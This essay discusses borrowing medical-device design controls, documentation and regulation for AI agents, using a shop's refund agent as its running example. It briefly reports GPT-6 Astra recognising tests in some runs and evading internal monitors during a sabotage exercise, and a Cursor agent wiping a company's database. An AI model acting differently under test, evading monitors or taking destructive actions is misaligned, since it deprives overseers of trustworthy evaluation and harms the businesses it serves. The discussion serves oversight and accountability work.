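AI companies release models faster than a small developer can retest an agent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is dated 9 June 2026. Its system cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 followed on 30 June and 24 July. At that pace, the shop's developer would retest about 16 times a year and spend more than 1,100 hours doing it. The side-by-side comparison alone takes two weeks, so one round would barely end before the next began.

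But the shop doesn't need every new model. Those releases belong to different product lines, and a developer can keep a dated version until the supplier retires it. Changing models twice a year would take about 140 hours. The shop would go without some improvements between changes, and if a new model fixed a serious weakness, the shop would have to fit in an extra round.

The companies that make the models can't skip releases in this way, but they can automate far more of the work. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's coding work, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is close to what a device maker would call validation, since the tasks came from real use. However, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 8.83% of runs, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic, and adding more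 runs doesn't fix this weakness.

For the largest companies, paying for testing is probably easier than setting a pass mark in advance and delaying a release when the model misses it, while competitors release something every few weeks.

### Records written by machine

An AI agent could also write much of the design file. *Agentic AI for Change Management* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues) describes a tool that assesses proposed changes to medical devices that use AI. The tool's 35 sections include risk class, software safety and cybersecurity. For MemoryTell, a new device maker, the paper reports a 68% cut in assessment time, a rise in document completeness from 62% to 98%, and full traceability from hazards to tests.

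The paper's highlights call these projected benefits "theoretical", and its cover letter is dated 10 February 2026. St John Lynch (2026) records in *AI-agentic Change Management Process (AIa-CMP) software tool* that MemoryTell received the tool on 20 May, more than three months later. Whether the tool saves that much time is still unknown.

According to *Change Description*, the tool's own web page, a full draft takes 15 to 20 minutes, and the user can do other work while it runs. A person then approves, modifies or rejects each section, and the tool logs every action. It separately lists the new work that somebody must finish before the change goes ahead. A named person signs the final record and declares it accurate.

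Much of the work on a design file is clerical, such as copying version numbers, listing permissions and finding which tests a change affects. Ordinary software can take many of these facts directly from the product, which is more reliable than having a model describe them. Automating this work is attractive to a small company because it leaves engineers more time to work on hazards.

Completeness is a risky measure because it shows only that a person or a model has filled in the sections. A hazard analysis is useful because the people writing it have to think about what could go wrong and may then change the design. If a model writes 35 plausible sections after the design is finished, the company's file looks better but its product is unchanged. Device makers already wrote some records late by hand, and models make this easier. Models have also rated car hazards poorly, which is another reason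 not to trust an unchecked draft.

A company could check whether its reviewers are reading by planting ten errors in a draft, such as a missing hazard or a test result from the wrong version, and counting how many they catch. It could also check the approval log, because someone who approves 35 sections in four minutes hasn't read them. A person should make the most important judgements, including which hazards matter and which remaining risks are acceptable, before the model drafts anything. Otherwise the reviewer starts from the model's answer and has to notice what it left out.

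### What laws and standards already require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring design controls outside medicine. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system that includes written procedures for "design, design control and design verification" and covers testing before, during and after development, risk management, record-keeping and monitoring after sale. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An agent that rejects job applicants would fall under Article 17, but the refund agent almost certainly wouldn't.

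American state laws apply to a different group, the largest developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reports, according to The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028. An audit could provide some of the outside checking that a voluntary design file lacks. But these laws focus on catastrophic harm, and none requires a shop or its software supplier to trace a refund limit to a test.

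Singapore published a voluntary framework specifically for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access while planning it, decide where a person must approve an action, test the whole workflow before deployment and monitor it afterwards. A developer with a good design file would already have documented most of this.

The most detailed comparison of existing rules with what agents need comes from the drug industry. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) examined seven groups of regulations and standards, including the EU's AI Act, the FDA's guidance on software assurance and the international standard for AI management. They found good coverage of intended use, risk classification, data and change control, but only partial coverage in most sources of what they call "agent design controls". They use the term for enforced limits on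 permissions, blocked actions and rules for stopping, which is narrower than the legal meaning of "design controls". They also found that few sources define how to reconstruct an agent's steps after a run.

A developer could comply with most of these documents without deciding which tools the agent may use. Burugupalli and colleagues fill this gap with ten kinds of evidence, from a statement of intended use to a register of outside suppliers. The riskier the agent, the more work they expect. They judge risk by everything the agent could reach through its credentials if a control failed, even if its official job is narrow.

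Burugupalli and colleagues' formula multiplies an autonomy score from 1 to 10 by factors for how hard the action is to reverse, how hard the agent is to understand and who could be hurt. The refund agent scores 7 for autonomy because it carries out approved actions within limits. If its payments are partly reversible and its decisions partly explainable, with no effect on patients, the result is 7 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1 = 10.9, or "high". The researchers also tried milder factors, which would give 7 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 = 8.5, or "moderate". In their tests, three of four uses dropped a category under the milder factors. They call the numbers illustrative, and nobody has yet measured whether the method finds more faults. The team, mostly from AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA, plans a trial of 12 to 18 months.

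### The arguments for and against borrowing

The idea of borrowing the design history file from medical devices predates today's AI agents. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, several of them at Google, proposed that companies audit their own AI systems before release. An internal team would set the scope, map the people involved, collect documents, test the system and then decide what to do about the risks. The team would use FMEA and keep everything in an "algorithmic design history file", modelled on the device maker's. Raji and her colleagues saw internal audits as a way to catch harm before release, since outside auditors usually arrive afterward. They conceded that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that careful auditing is slow in an industry that values speed.

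In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, addressed the problem of independence by recommending FDA-style oversight of foundation models. Developers would have to show a regulator that a model is safe before they could proceed. This goes much further than design controls, which let the company approve its own product, and it would need a regulator with enough expertise to challenge the largest AI companies.

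The sharpest objection comes from Kim (2026), who also wants stronger checks before sale. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* argues that even medical AI isn't a medical device. Congress wrote the device law in 1976 for physical objects, and the FDA later extended it to software and then to AI. Kim considers the second extension worse than the first, because a learned model consists of statistical relationships rather than instructions someone wrote. He points out that 96% of AI-enabled devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance. He would consider regulating medical AI as a drug or creating a new centre to evaluate it. If device regulation fails for medical AI, extending it to shops and software companies looks like a mistake.

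The best reply to Kim's objection is that developers would borrow only design controls, not 510(k) clearance. They could write down hazards and cap payments without having to show that an agent resembles an older one. Most of the refund agent's strongest safeguards are also ordinary code, which the device rules have covered for decades. The objection still applies to the parts of the agent that aren't ordinary code. No specification describes how a model will judge a customer's story, so an agent that makes dangerous decisions by judgement needs something closer to a drug trial, with a fixed version, a defined group of users and measured outcomes. Clause 7.3 allows such a trial as validation but doesn't specify how demanding it must be.

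Others would put most of the effort into monitoring after release. Innolitics's case for monitoring medical devices is even stronger for a general-purpose agent, because nobody can foresee all its uses and its model may change every few weeks. Supporters of this approach disagree with Kim, who distrusts the FDA's shift towards surveillance after sale because the agency has a poor record of acting on what it finds.

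Supporters of design controls can answer that some actions can do damage before a monitor can stop them. The Cursor agent that wiped a company's database took nine seconds. A monitor also needs a written definition of failure, which is most of what a requirement is. And developers can't assume that monitors will keep working. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers asked it to sabotage a task, although a specialised monitor with access to the whole trajectory caught nearly all such attempts by its sister model, GPT-6 Sol.

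The other side can reply that release can happen in stages. A small pilot like the refund agent's reveals real failures at little cost, perhaps less than a long analysis. That is a good answer for refunds, but not for an agent that can break into other companies' systems, because a single failure in a small trial could do serious harm, even before any customer has access. OpenAI now requires its most capable models to pass alignment tests before its own staff can use them widely as coding agents.
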